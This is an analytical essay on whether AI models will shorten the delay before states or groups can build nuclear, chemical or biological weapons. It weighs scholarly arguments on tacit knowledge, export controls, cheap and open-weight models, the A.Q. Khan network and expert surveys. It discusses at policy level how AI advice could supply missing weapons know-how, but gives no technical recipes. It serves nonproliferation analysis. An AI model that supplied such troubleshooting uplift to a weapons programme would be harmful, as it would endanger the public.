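# Will AI speed the spread of weapons of mass destruction? Forecasts of how fast technology chokepoints will weaken

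## What weapons chokepoints are and how they weaken

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's former advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, traces the basic technologies of all three to the First and Second World Wars. Yet eighty years after the first atomic bombs, only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Even Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who favoured the spread of nuclear weapons, called its pace "glacial" (cited in Montgomery, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*). Whether artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up that spread depends on what has kept it slow.

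Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because some governments chose not to build them. More than a dozen countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, on their own. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that most of these countries stopped short of a weapon and seem content with the option of building one. The number of nuclear-armed states therefore reflects both how hard the weapons are to make and how many governments want them.

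The rest of the explanation is chokepoints, which are materials, machines or skills that a weapons programme needs and that few suppliers or people can provide. A proliferator is a state or group that seeks a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon it does not have. The access lag is the time from when a technology first works reliably to when a proliferator can use it.

Governments maintain chokepoints mainly through export controls, which require a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that these controls cannot completely block proliferation, but that by raising the cost and difficulty of a weapons programme they "buy valuable time" for other measures to work.

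That delay appears to have been useful. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts ten dedicated nuclear weapons projects that began between 1970 and 2010. Governments abandoned six of them, five within 13 years (Syria's after an Israeli air strike). A longer delay leaves more time for a government to fall, lose interest, strike a bargain or suffer an attack.

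### The parts of the lag

A proliferator has several different jobs to do before a mature technology is of any use to it:

- Learning what to do, which means finding the published science, understanding it and choosing a method.
- Designing for local conditions. A borrowed design carries assumptions about the factories, suppliers and engineers around it, and Montgomery points out that a technology which presumes easy access to precision engineering may fail, or even set a programme back, where there is none.
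- Obtaining equipment and materials, the part that export controls bear on most directly.
- Making the process work, which is mostly a matter of finding out why it doesn't.
- Producing enough. A process that succeeds once on a bench may be years away from steady output.

These jobs overlap. When practical work fails, people may have to revise the design, and a new design means new purchases. All the jobs also depend on what Montgomery calls absorption capacity: money, the ability to focus and experiment, and an organisation mature enough to take in a new technology. For example, the customers of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network received centrifuge plans and parts but lacked the trained people to use them.

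### Know-how that does not travel on paper

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into articles, drawings and instructions. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The classic study of the difference is about a civilian laser.

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed the seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though there was a considerable literature by then and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through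 visits, telephone calls and people changing jobs, and often needed more than one visit.

The details missing from the articles could be very small. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described the usual mistake. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally set a big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and built one too.

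A lack of know-how could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A British laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. These workarounds are small examples of designing for local conditions, and Collins estimated that not knowing about them added perhaps six months and £2,000 to the work.

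How much of this knowledge was impossible to write down matters for AI, because software can pass on what has been made explicit. Collins held that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules which may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His laser evidence is more mixed. Some details went unwritten because the source laboratories did not know that they mattered. Others went unwritten because scientists were competing; one told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Once someone has noticed that the wire must be short, the advice fits in a sentence. Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, which an American laboratory was trying to follow, though its first act was to telephone the article's authors. So at least part of what counts as tacit knowledge at one time can become explicit later, though this does not extend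 to skill of hand and eye.

In a second case, physicists at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder rings after being set vibrating, and reported times that the best Western experiments could not match. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that the West repeated the result only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. The Russian method included hanging the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group had to visit Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team had to make a return visit, before the technique was passed on. Besides sharing this tacit knowledge, Collins says, the two sides had to come to trust each other.

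Weapons programmes also depend on this sort of know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if one generation of designers retired without training another, building nuclear weapons again would partly mean reinventing them. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

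Know-how is still only one requirement among many. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a state needs besides the will, and most of it is tangible or institutional: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, and organisations that can run a very large construction project.

### Chokepoint decay

Chokepoint decay is the shortening of the access lag, or the fall in the cost and skill needed, as a technology spreads. Chokepoints were decaying long before AI. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states could already build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, because information had become more accessible and design and manufacturing tools had steadily improved. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and on formerly secret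 American and British government studies. He told MIT News that the tools needed for proliferation were state of the art in the 1950s, and that the barrier they formed slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Hymans found that later nuclear projects took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, so other factors must matter too. All seven projects that states launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched from 1970 on, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average, and the outcome of Iran's was still undecided.

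The 17-year average comes from just three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea). Hymans warns that all lists of past proliferators are unreliable, though he adds that other lists show the same trends. He counts from a government's decision to pursue the bomb, so his averages measure the length of a project, not the access lag. South Africa's project took five years, for example, but finished 34 years after the first American test.

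Even so, the two findings are more compatible than they seem, because Kemp is describing the machines and Hymans the organisations that have to make them work. Hymans argues that projects have slowed because leaders in states with weak institutions tend to manage their scientists badly, and so wreck their own projects. Kemp also says that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that could not. But he thinks such incompetence will stop only a small subset of future proliferators, whereas Hymans considers it the main reason projects now drag on or fail. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp still considers controls useful against higher-performance centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges, and thinks that in cases like Libya and Iraq they can make a government's internal weaknesses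 worse.

One chokepoint can weaken while the total delay grows, if something else is holding the project up. Anyone who claims that AI will shorten the delay has to identify which part it shortens and whether that part was holding the project up.

### Where the delay lies for each type of weapon

The main chokepoint for nuclear weapons is obtaining and producing fissile material, uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment, in a companion paper to its 1993 report, ranked nuclear weapons as harder and more expensive to make than chemical or biological weapons. It also noted that the materials and the equipment for making them have few civilian uses. That makes them easier to control, because suspicious orders are easier to spot when there is little legitimate trade.

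Biological weapons are close to the other extreme. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, stresses how far the field overlaps with commercial biotechnology, where much of the equipment and training has legitimate uses. The delay lies more in making the process work than in getting equipment or training, because living organisms behave unpredictably and laboratory skill takes practice.

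Chemical weapons do not depend on living systems, and the methods for making the older agents are well established. According to Bajema and Zarka, the difficulty is obtaining large quantities of the starting chemicals and then handling toxic substances without having an accident or being discovered. Obtaining materials and producing enough therefore account for more of the delay, though hands-on skill is still necessary.

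This is only an outline, and Kemp would dispute the nuclear part of it for any state that can make its own centrifuges. But it means the same AI system could matter a good deal for one weapon and very little for another. Excellent laboratory advice, for example, directly addresses the biological bottleneck but does not supply uranium.

### What a forecast of acceleration may mean

The claim that AI will speed proliferation can mean that a programme takes less time, needs less money or skill, or is more likely to succeed. People often confuse these, but they don't always change together. Hymans's three late successes took about 17 years on average. If better tools had allowed one of the abandoned projects to succeed after 29 years, the average would have risen to about 20 years, even though proliferation had become easier.

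Which meaning matters most depends on who the proliferator is. A capable state that persists will probably succeed, so it is most useful to forecast how many years other governments have to notice and respond. A private group, such as a terrorist organisation, will most likely fail, so it is more useful to forecast how much AI changes its chance of success. Bajema and Zarka therefore separate help for novices from "raising the ceiling", which means making already skilled and well-funded proliferators more capable. The experts they interviewed expected states with strong technical resources to gain the most, partly because such states can build AI systems around their own data, while private groups would mostly have to use what is publicly available.

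AI might shorten the lag in three ways. Automated engineering design could propose and compare designs on a computer, including ones adapted to the parts and suppliers available. Troubleshooting advice could help people work out why a process is failing, as visits and telephone calls did for the laser builders. Robotic laboratories, where machines run experiments and AI sometimes chooses them based on earlier results, could complete more trials with fewer trained people.

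Forecasts about these routes rarely state the access lag in years. In Bajema and Zarka's survey, specialists rated how far they agreed with statements about how AI would affect each stage of weapons development over the following five to ten years. Between 17 and 53 people answered each core question. Their answers show where experts expect AI to help, but not how much time it would save. Other studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources, or estimate the probability of an attack. The forecasts can therefore be compared only through proxies for the lag. An uplift result is evidence about skill, and the probability of an attack also depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out. Converting either into years requires assuming which part of the lag was holding the proliferator up.

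## The case that AI will shorten the delay

People who expect AI to speed up proliferation mostly assume that a shortage of expertise is what has held proliferators up. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make the fullest academic case for this view. They also built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding a weapons programme and finding it, the Relative Advantage Index. But the model takes the pace of AI progress as an input, so their reasons for expecting acceleration are in the qualitative argument that precedes it. They don't number their premises, which run roughly like this:

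1. General-purpose AI models can do some of the work of scarce experts, including passing on tacit knowledge.
2. AI companies will keep making these models better at science and engineering because customers pay for it, whether or not anyone wants the weapons uses.
3. Software spreads much faster than machines do.
4. AI works together with other technologies that are spreading, such as computer simulation and additive manufacturing (building parts layer by layer from a digital file, also called 3D printing).

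If all four hold, a weapons programme needs fewer specialists and probably less time, and governments that had been put off by the difficulty "may come to view a bomb as feasible".

### Standing in for experts

Allison and Herzog focus mainly on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They say these models did about as well as undergraduates on certain standardised tests in 2023, and by 2025 showed competence in specialised scientific and engineering skills that only human experts were once thought to have. They concede that this expertise is often narrow and that the models can be less reliable than human researchers. In their worst case, the most capable systems rival whole weapons design teams within a few years.

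Much of an expert's work on a project is explicit, such as reading the literature, choosing a method or checking a calculation, and it is easy to see how a language model could help with that. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, they make the bolder suggestion that AI could make tacit knowledge more accessible. They also suggest that it could speed up research by identifying dead ends and helping to plan the work.

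AI might have shortened the delay in building the civilian laser that Collins studied. Someone whose laser would not fire could have described the set-up to an AI model, and a model good at analyzing fast electrical discharges might have identified the long wire as a possible cause even if no article had mentioned it. That could have saved a visit to another laboratory. It is harder to see how a model could have replaced the visits that passed on the sapphire technique.

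Allison and Herzog offer little evidence on this point. One of the two works they cite for it, a philosophy paper by Budding, is about whether language models themselves have tacit knowledge, not whether they can give a beginner the skills of an experienced machinist.

But the case depends mostly on the premise that AI can stand in for scarce experts. If it can't, commercial pressure and rapid spread will only make an unhelpful tool more common, and new machines will still go unused until someone can run them. Researchers could test the premise by comparing people who do unfamiliar physical work with and without AI, and checking whether what they make works. This would be better evidence than exam scores, which can't confirm the premise. Trials with novices are one version of this test. A closer match to a state's programme would be a competent engineering team that enters a civilian field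 new to it, uses AI in place of the usual hired specialists, and finishes sooner than such teams used to.

### Skill that nobody ordered

Before the current AI models existed, He and Degtyarev (2023) argued in *AI and atoms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that all three kinds of industrial AI they identified could eventually make nuclear material production cheaper, safer and more efficient. The first kind finds faults, for instance by learning a healthy pump's normal readings and raising an alarm when they change. The second optimises a design or process, and manufacturers had already used it to set up racing cars and design diesel engine pistons. The third makes discoveries, as AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures.

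They said, though, that fault-finding and optimisation would work only for a producer with data from the relevant machines, and that discovery was at such an early stage in the nuclear sciences that few applications were ready to adopt. So in 2023 the argument applied mostly to people who already ran a production process and wanted to improve it, since a newcomer has no operating records to train an AI on.

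A specialised AI tool gets built only if some industry will pay for it, so AI was not applied to many weapons-relevant problems. Allison and Herzog think general-purpose models change this, because a developer earns more by making its model good at all of mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. On their account, a model sold for spreadsheets or drug discovery also gains weapons-relevant skills.

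The commercial half of this premise is hard to dispute, since investment in AI does not depend on any government wanting a weapons adviser. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who noted that governments developed and still tightly control nuclear weapons technology, whereas private companies drive AI research for commercial ends. The report compares the Manhattan Project's cost, under $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres.

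AI's skill is less certain to carry over to fields with little public data. Bajema and Zarka, whose study centres on data, argue that today's AI has a direct effect only where someone has already turned the relevant part of the work into data or automated it with machines that AI can improve. A general model can explain textbook engineering without any plant's records, but it may well need a particular plant's records to work out why that plant is malfunctioning.

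One way to check whether AI progress in popular fields carries over to neglected ones, as Allison and Herzog argue, would be to test successive general models on obscure civilian engineering problems that have little commercial value and few publications. If scores on these problems rise in step with scores in popular fields, Allison and Herzog are right. Even then, people may not be able to use everything a model can do, since, as they note, some developers test for dangerous capabilities or decline to publish their models' parameters.

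### Falling prices and free copies

AI spreads quickly by some measures. According to Shaw and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 50 million users in less than two months, while the Internet took seven years and the car 62. They note that this was possible because people already had computers, internet connections and electricity. But signing up is easy, and the number of users doesn't show how many could do anything new.

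Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, makes a stronger argument in *AI and Cheap Weapons*. He claims that AI can be used to design cheap and highly lethal weapons, and that AI capable of this will keep getting cheaper. He calls the result "Proliferation by Default", where "default" means what happens if governments do little to intervene. Many of the skills that make a model valuable in medicine or industry would also be useful to a weapons maker, so dangerous capabilities spread along with useful ones even if nobody intends it.

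Choussat explains the mechanism in a sequel, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* (2025). Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are increasingly expensive to train. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls, because better algorithms need less computation and chips improve. He estimates that the effective computation a dollar buys roughly triples each year, and that the gains will taper off from around 2040.

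Choussat's worked example is an AI that gives expert-level advice across the sciences. He estimates that a leading company could afford to train one by the early 2030s, and he imagines a start-up doing it in 2035 with $110 million. If the cost kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would be about $4 million by 2038. These dates depend on a rough estimate of the computation needed to train a model whose scientific papers nobody could tell from a human expert's. Choussat treats that estimate as a soft upper bound, so the capability could arrive earlier and cost less.

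A proliferator may not need to train its own model. A trained model is a file that fits on a high-end memory stick, and once someone has stolen or published it, nobody can recall the copies. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Cheaper training also means that more developers will have models that can be stolen.

Choussat compares AI with cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. High costs like this helped the American government keep a near-monopoly for about thirty years. It lost control after academic researchers published their own methods in the late 1970s and personal computers became powerful enough to run them.

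Even this example had an access lag. RSA, the best known of the new methods, was public by the late 1970s, but Choussat says consumers lacked the computing power to run it until the early 1990s. He expects a similar interval with AI, a "nonproliferation window" in which only the largest developers can afford a dangerous capability and governments still have time to restrict it.

This premise is the easiest to check. Researchers can record how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of frontier models, and how much the hardware to run them costs. But cheap AI will make a weapons programme much cheaper only if advice was a large part of its cost.

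### From advice to equipment

A weapons programme needs parts and materials as well as advice. Allison and Herzog argue that additive manufacturing and computer-controlled machine tools could let a programme make components it would otherwise have to import, in less conspicuous factories. Simulation could replace some calculations and tests that used to need large teams or full-scale trials. Many of these tools are open-source or on general sale.

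Bajema and Zarka describe such technologies as bridges between AI and the physical world. A 3D printer or a gene synthesiser runs on digital instructions, so AI that improves the instructions can improve the physical product. They present this as a possibility, and conclude that AI's overall effect on proliferation so far has been evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

This premise matters almost as much for nuclear weapons as the premise that AI can substitute for experts, because it is the one that concerns how a proliferator gets fissile material. Several of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed were seriously worried about AI combined with advanced manufacturing for this reason, though they also emphasised the difficulty of creating and maintaining a nuclear weapons enterprise. Allison and Herzog also accept that, even with "superintelligent design aids", the supply of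 material and how fast a plant can process it would still constrain a programme.

Confirming the premise would require evidence that makers can repeatedly produce parts that meet a demanding specification and keep working in service, without the specialists and imported machines that the job normally needs. Printing a part of the right shape would not be enough. Civilian industries such as aerospace would be a good place to look for this evidence, since they have strict standards and a strong incentive to save on skilled labour.

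### Which proliferators, and which weapons

The conclusion has a moderate version, in which a state that already has engineers saves some years, and a strong version, in which small groups gain capabilities that only states used to have.

Allison and Herzog write about states, and most of what they say supports the moderate version, which requires AI to replace experts only partly because the state brings its own staff, money and factories. AI would probably save the most time for countries with a solid industrial base and little nuclear experience. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technically advanced states that know how to carry out every stage of producing nuclear fuel and have not built weapons. These states could use AI very well, but they already have the experts it is supposed to replace. A country without competent engineers would struggle to tell good advice from bad.

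It is unclear how many years they would save. Allison and Herzog's model uses abstract scores for the ability to hide and to detect a programme, and Choussat's dates are for the price of AI, so neither estimates the access lag.

Choussat holds the strong version for some weapons but not others, distinguishing those limited mainly by expertise from those limited by physical materials. Biological weapons are his clearest example of the first kind, and he thinks better technical advice could also make chemical weapons easier to produce. He does not extend the argument to a private nuclear bomb. Even a group given all the necessary expertise, he says, would still face the "irreducible physical costs" of enriching uranium and of large-scale manufacturing.

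Choussat's main historical evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult was rich, yet its biological weapons failed and its chemical attack was much less deadly than it could have been. He blames the cult's poor understanding of the weapons and thinks technical help would have made them many orders of magnitude more lethal.

However, according to a footnote in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the cult had earlier made a much better chemical product, but its leaders destroyed the plant after a spill because they feared the police would notice. They then rushed to make the material for the attack at a backup laboratory. Better advice might have prevented the spill but would not have removed the fear of discovery. The biological failures fit Choussat's explanation better, though one cult's experience isn't enough to tell how often expertise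 is the only thing missing.

Others also take the strong version seriously. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical means as a credible concern. Nuclear terrorism is missing from that list, which matches Choussat's distinction.

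Confirming the strong version would require people without training to complete a whole demanding laboratory project with AI's help. Success at one step would not be enough, because a small group must complete every step and has few people to fall back on. In a later essay, Choussat goes further and argues that enormous amounts of AI labour applied to basic science would reveal many cheap new ways to cause mass destruction. This claim concerns weapons nobody has invented yet, so the access lag for mature technologies has little bearing on it.

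### Why earlier technologies caused no wave

Computer-controlled machine tools, cheap computing and the Internet spread around the world, but no wave of new nuclear states followed. Montgomery infers from this that states may also struggle to absorb AI, as they did with earlier technologies that were complex and required tacit knowledge and capable institutions.

Allison and Herzog answer that those technologies were mostly hardware, which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how to work it. They argue that AI supplies the expertise whose absence slowed earlier adopters. A.Q. Khan's customers fit this argument because they lacked trained people, so an AI model that could train staff or do part of their work would have addressed their actual problem.

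They add that general-purpose AI is already used throughout business, so most states will have people who are skilled at using it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison makes their argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because drone racers had already practised almost exactly the skill the army wanted, on similar equipment. Someone who uses AI all day in an office has learned to get good answers from it, which is useful, but has not learned to run an industrial process.

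The reply is also incomplete. Allison and Herzog name three things that slowed earlier adopters: complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions. Better expertise could help with the first two, but it does much less about weak institutions. Hymans blames the slow pace of recent projects on leaders who manage their scientists badly. Allison and Herzog could respond that a programme with fewer specialists has fewer people to mismanage, but the same leaders would still set the deadlines and choose whom to believe, and they could ignore an AI model's advice as easily as a scientist's.

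## The case that AI will change little

Sceptics mostly accept that AI could help a weapons programme, but they doubt it will change the outcome much, because a programme that gets past one obstacle soon meets another and other governments react. Montgomery makes this argument about emerging technologies in general, using the history of nuclear proliferation. Bajema and Zarka asked specialists about all three kinds of weapon and reached a similar conclusion.

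### Four stages from access to effect

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages and lists what can limit its effect at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, the technology's complexity, a poor fit with local industry, low absorption capacity |
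| Integration | They alter their existing systems to make use of it | The complexity of the whole programme, poor governance, weak motivation, an inability to manufacture at home |
| Stabilization | Other governments try to contain or reverse the spread | Stronger norms, confidence-building measures, arms control, ways of showing that a programme is civilian |

Adopting a technology is different from integrating it. A car factory has adopted welding robots once they weld reliably, but integrating them also means rearranging the production line, the supply of parts and the shifts around them, which may take much longer.

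AI advice would help a weapons programme mainly with adoption, where the main obstacles are missing know-how and complexity. It would help less with integration. Montgomery points out that a programme built around one way of producing fissile material may find it hard to switch to another. He also cites research suggesting that regimes centred on one leader (military ones aside) pursue nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often than other governments.

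AI could make a large difference to a proliferator's chances even if many obstacles remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a proliferator has a 30% chance of succeeding at adoption and then a 20% chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles, which gives it a 6% chance overall. If AI raised the chance of adoption to 60%, the proliferator would still probably fail, but its overall chance of success would double to 12%.

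Montgomery's conclusion therefore follows only if the proliferators that AI helps through adoption are unusually likely to fail later, or if other governments respond strongly enough to cancel the gain. He has some evidence for both. He supports the first by arguing that the states that seek outside help are often the least able to use it. His evidence for the second comes mostly from one case.

### The A.Q. Khan network

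Montgomery chose the Khan network because one would most expect the spread of technology to speed up proliferation there. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and brought them to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, helping them much more directly than a general-purpose tool would. If even this help did little to speed up proliferation, Montgomery reasons, there is considerably less reason to worry about general-purpose technologies.

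The plans served Pakistan poorly. Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Like the laser articles that Collins studied, they also didn't explain design choices, such as those of materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine, and switching to Khan's caused further delay because it had to revise all its plans for enrichment. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

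Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties, along with used and broken parts. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. The programmes also had problems of management and motive. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed, which harmed both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip.

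The network also made its customers easier to find, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies that learned to recognise those parts could trace them. The American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 the two governments tracked a shipment of parts from the factory and had the German-owned ship carrying it, the BBC China, intercepted. Discovering the network revealed aspects of the customers' programmes, and knowledge of their equipment later helped with the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant. Governments also tightened export controls.

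Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. He uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for this pattern, in which reactions to a change undo much of it. He expects a similar reaction if any emerging technology significantly lowers the barriers to proliferation.

The case study is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Montgomery draws. The six-year and two-year figures are for different machines, built in countries with different industries. Montgomery himself says Pakistan's weak industrial base held it back, so Pakistan might have needed more than two years even for the simpler machine. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the stolen plans delayed Pakistan by four years.

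The two-year average is also a problem for sceptics. If countries using their own engineers needed only about two years to develop a basic machine, the Khan network shows only that a bad shortcut can waste time, and good help could still be useful.

North Korea is the exception among the customers. It was the best able to manufacture for itself, and it got the most use from the network. It chose a better design and moved quickly to making the parts itself, probably succeeding by 2009. Montgomery argues that the network did not materially speed up North Korea's first weapon, because its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. That is a fair point about timing, but he also accepts that the centrifuges have no doubt added to its stockpile.

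How far the Libyan case applies to AI depends on which of these failures AI could have prevented. An AI adviser that could explain the designers' choices would have supplied some of what the plans lacked, but it would not have supervised Khan or given Libya a clearer purpose. Intelligence agencies might also have less to track, because a proliferator can run an open-weight model on its own computer without receiving a shipment, though any equipment the programme then ordered would still leave a trail.

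Montgomery's short passage on AI deals mostly with how it might help find hidden programmes, and does not consider language models that stand in for experts. He reasons from centrifuges and from earlier alarms, such as the one about 3D printing, that emerging technologies face the same barriers to adoption and integration. That is a sensible starting assumption, but he does not answer Allison and Herzog's point about expertise.

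### What the specialists expected

Bajema and Zarka asked about AI directly in a year-long study. They first reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, which they used to write a survey of about 150 questions covering every stage from research to delivery. They then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the results and worked through plausible scenarios.

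The survey was small, with most core questions answered by 20 to 42 people for nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 for biological weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka considered much of the existing literature speculative and had few historical cases to study, so they favoured experts who advise or support government decision-makers. Such experts know a lot about why real programmes struggle, but it is less clear that they are good at predicting AI progress, although some respondents had a background in AI.

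The published appendix contains no numerical ratings and condenses more than 200 pages of results into phrases such as "most respondents agreed" and "strong consensus". A reader can't tell a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one, and on a question with 17 answers, "most" could mean nine people. The study is better evidence of which reasons specialists find persuasive than of how confident they are.

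Bajema and Zarka summarise AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI may help an existing programme run simulations, maintain equipment and manufacture components, but it can't produce fissile material or replace practical experience, so it doesn't significantly reduce a programme's overall cost and risk. For biological weapons, they think AI could help most in early research, but the difficulties of working with living organisms remain. For chemical weapons, they expect only incremental gains, because the older methods already work and there is little reason to innovate.

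The survey's summary calls AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up people who could already do much of the work without bringing beginners up to their level. This is reassuring about beginners, but an accelerator saves time by definition, so the phrase partly supports the opposing view that AI will shorten delays. The appendix goes further. It singles out the possibility that AI combined with additive manufacturing could speed up nuclear development, and suggests that combining AI with other technologies could help overcome shortages of tacit knowledge. "Efficiency" and "accessibility" are also harder to separate than the phrase implies, because a state whose programme would otherwise run out of money or political support may be able to finish only if the programme becomes more efficient.

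The experts interviewed for the study said that states with strong technical resources would gain most from AI. In the appendix's tables on biological and chemical weapons, the biggest gains instead go to mid-level actors, meaning people with scientific training but no weapons experience. These findings are consistent if the benefit depends on both lacking some knowledge and being able to use it once AI supplies it. Beginners lack a lot of knowledge but can't carry out the advice. Several experts observed that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. An established nuclear power can carry out almost anything but has already refined its designs, so, according to the appendix, AI should matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons.

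This again points to countries with good engineers and little nuclear experience, and most of them have shown little sign of wanting the bomb.

### The argument from intent

Bajema and Zarka think intent matters as much as capability and that much of the writing about AI and biological weapons ignores it. Information relevant to biological weapons has become easier to find over the past thirty years, yet few private groups have acted on their interest. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get, use and control. The experts interviewed complained that risk analysts tend to imagine unusually inventive attackers, when most private groups and many states stay with methods they know. A proliferator might not use AI at all if it thought older methods were good enough.

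For states, Kemp's history of the centrifuge provides stronger evidence. According to Nextgov, he concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most of today's developing countries could arguably muster. He told MIT News that most states that could build a nuclear weapon would probably rather keep their economic and security ties than lose them over a weapon they don't urgently need. Norms against nuclear weapons add to the restraint. Montgomery likewise thinks Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany went no further than exploring the option because they lacked a clear motive.

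Kemp and Montgomery both give reasons to expect little from AI, but the reasons conflict, so a sceptic can't rely fully on both. Montgomery thinks the technical barriers are still high and that AI will not get most proliferators over them. Kemp thinks the barrier to a basic centrifuge disappeared decades ago, so AI has little left to remove. If Kemp is right, motives keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Kemp therefore called for a return to institutions that deal with motives, arguing that those focused on technology would be inadequate.

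Intent affects how many proliferators there are and how hard they try, but not how long a mature technology stays out of reach of a government that wants it. So the number of nuclear-armed states could stay at nine even if the access lag fell a long way. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, argue that the nuclear threshold, the position of a state that could build a weapon but has not, is becoming more important for proliferation strategy and policy. If AI helps more states reach that position, little may happen for years, but other countries would have less time to respond if a new security threat then led a government to decide to build a weapon. Kemp named North Korea, Iran and states whose existence is at stake as the difficult cases, because good relations with the rest of the world restrain them less.

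Intent may also depend partly on difficulty. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make some governments reconsider, drawing on the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who hold that proliferation requires both willingness and opportunity. A government might reconsider because AI made success look likelier, even if AI did not help it much. Such governments would be those that have a strong motive and have held back mainly because the work looked too hard. Kemp's evidence suggests that there are few of them, since many states found a basic centrifuge feasible and still stopped, but nobody has published a convincing count.

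Private groups' intentions are less reassuring than those of states. A state holds back largely to protect its alliances, trade and reputation, and a terrorist group has few of these to lose. The small number of past attempts is still evidence that few groups want such weapons or think them worth the trouble. But because attempts are so rare, a single group that behaves differently can change the record.

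### The models of 2026

Bajema and Zarka dated their study September 2025, and their paper came out in January 2026, so the specialists gave their answers before any of the 2026 models existed. They placed weight on the tendency of publicly available models to produce plausible but false answers that only someone with expertise can catch. The timing matters more for this reason, because the weakness can shrink with each new model, than for the need for fissile material, which does not depend on how good the models are.

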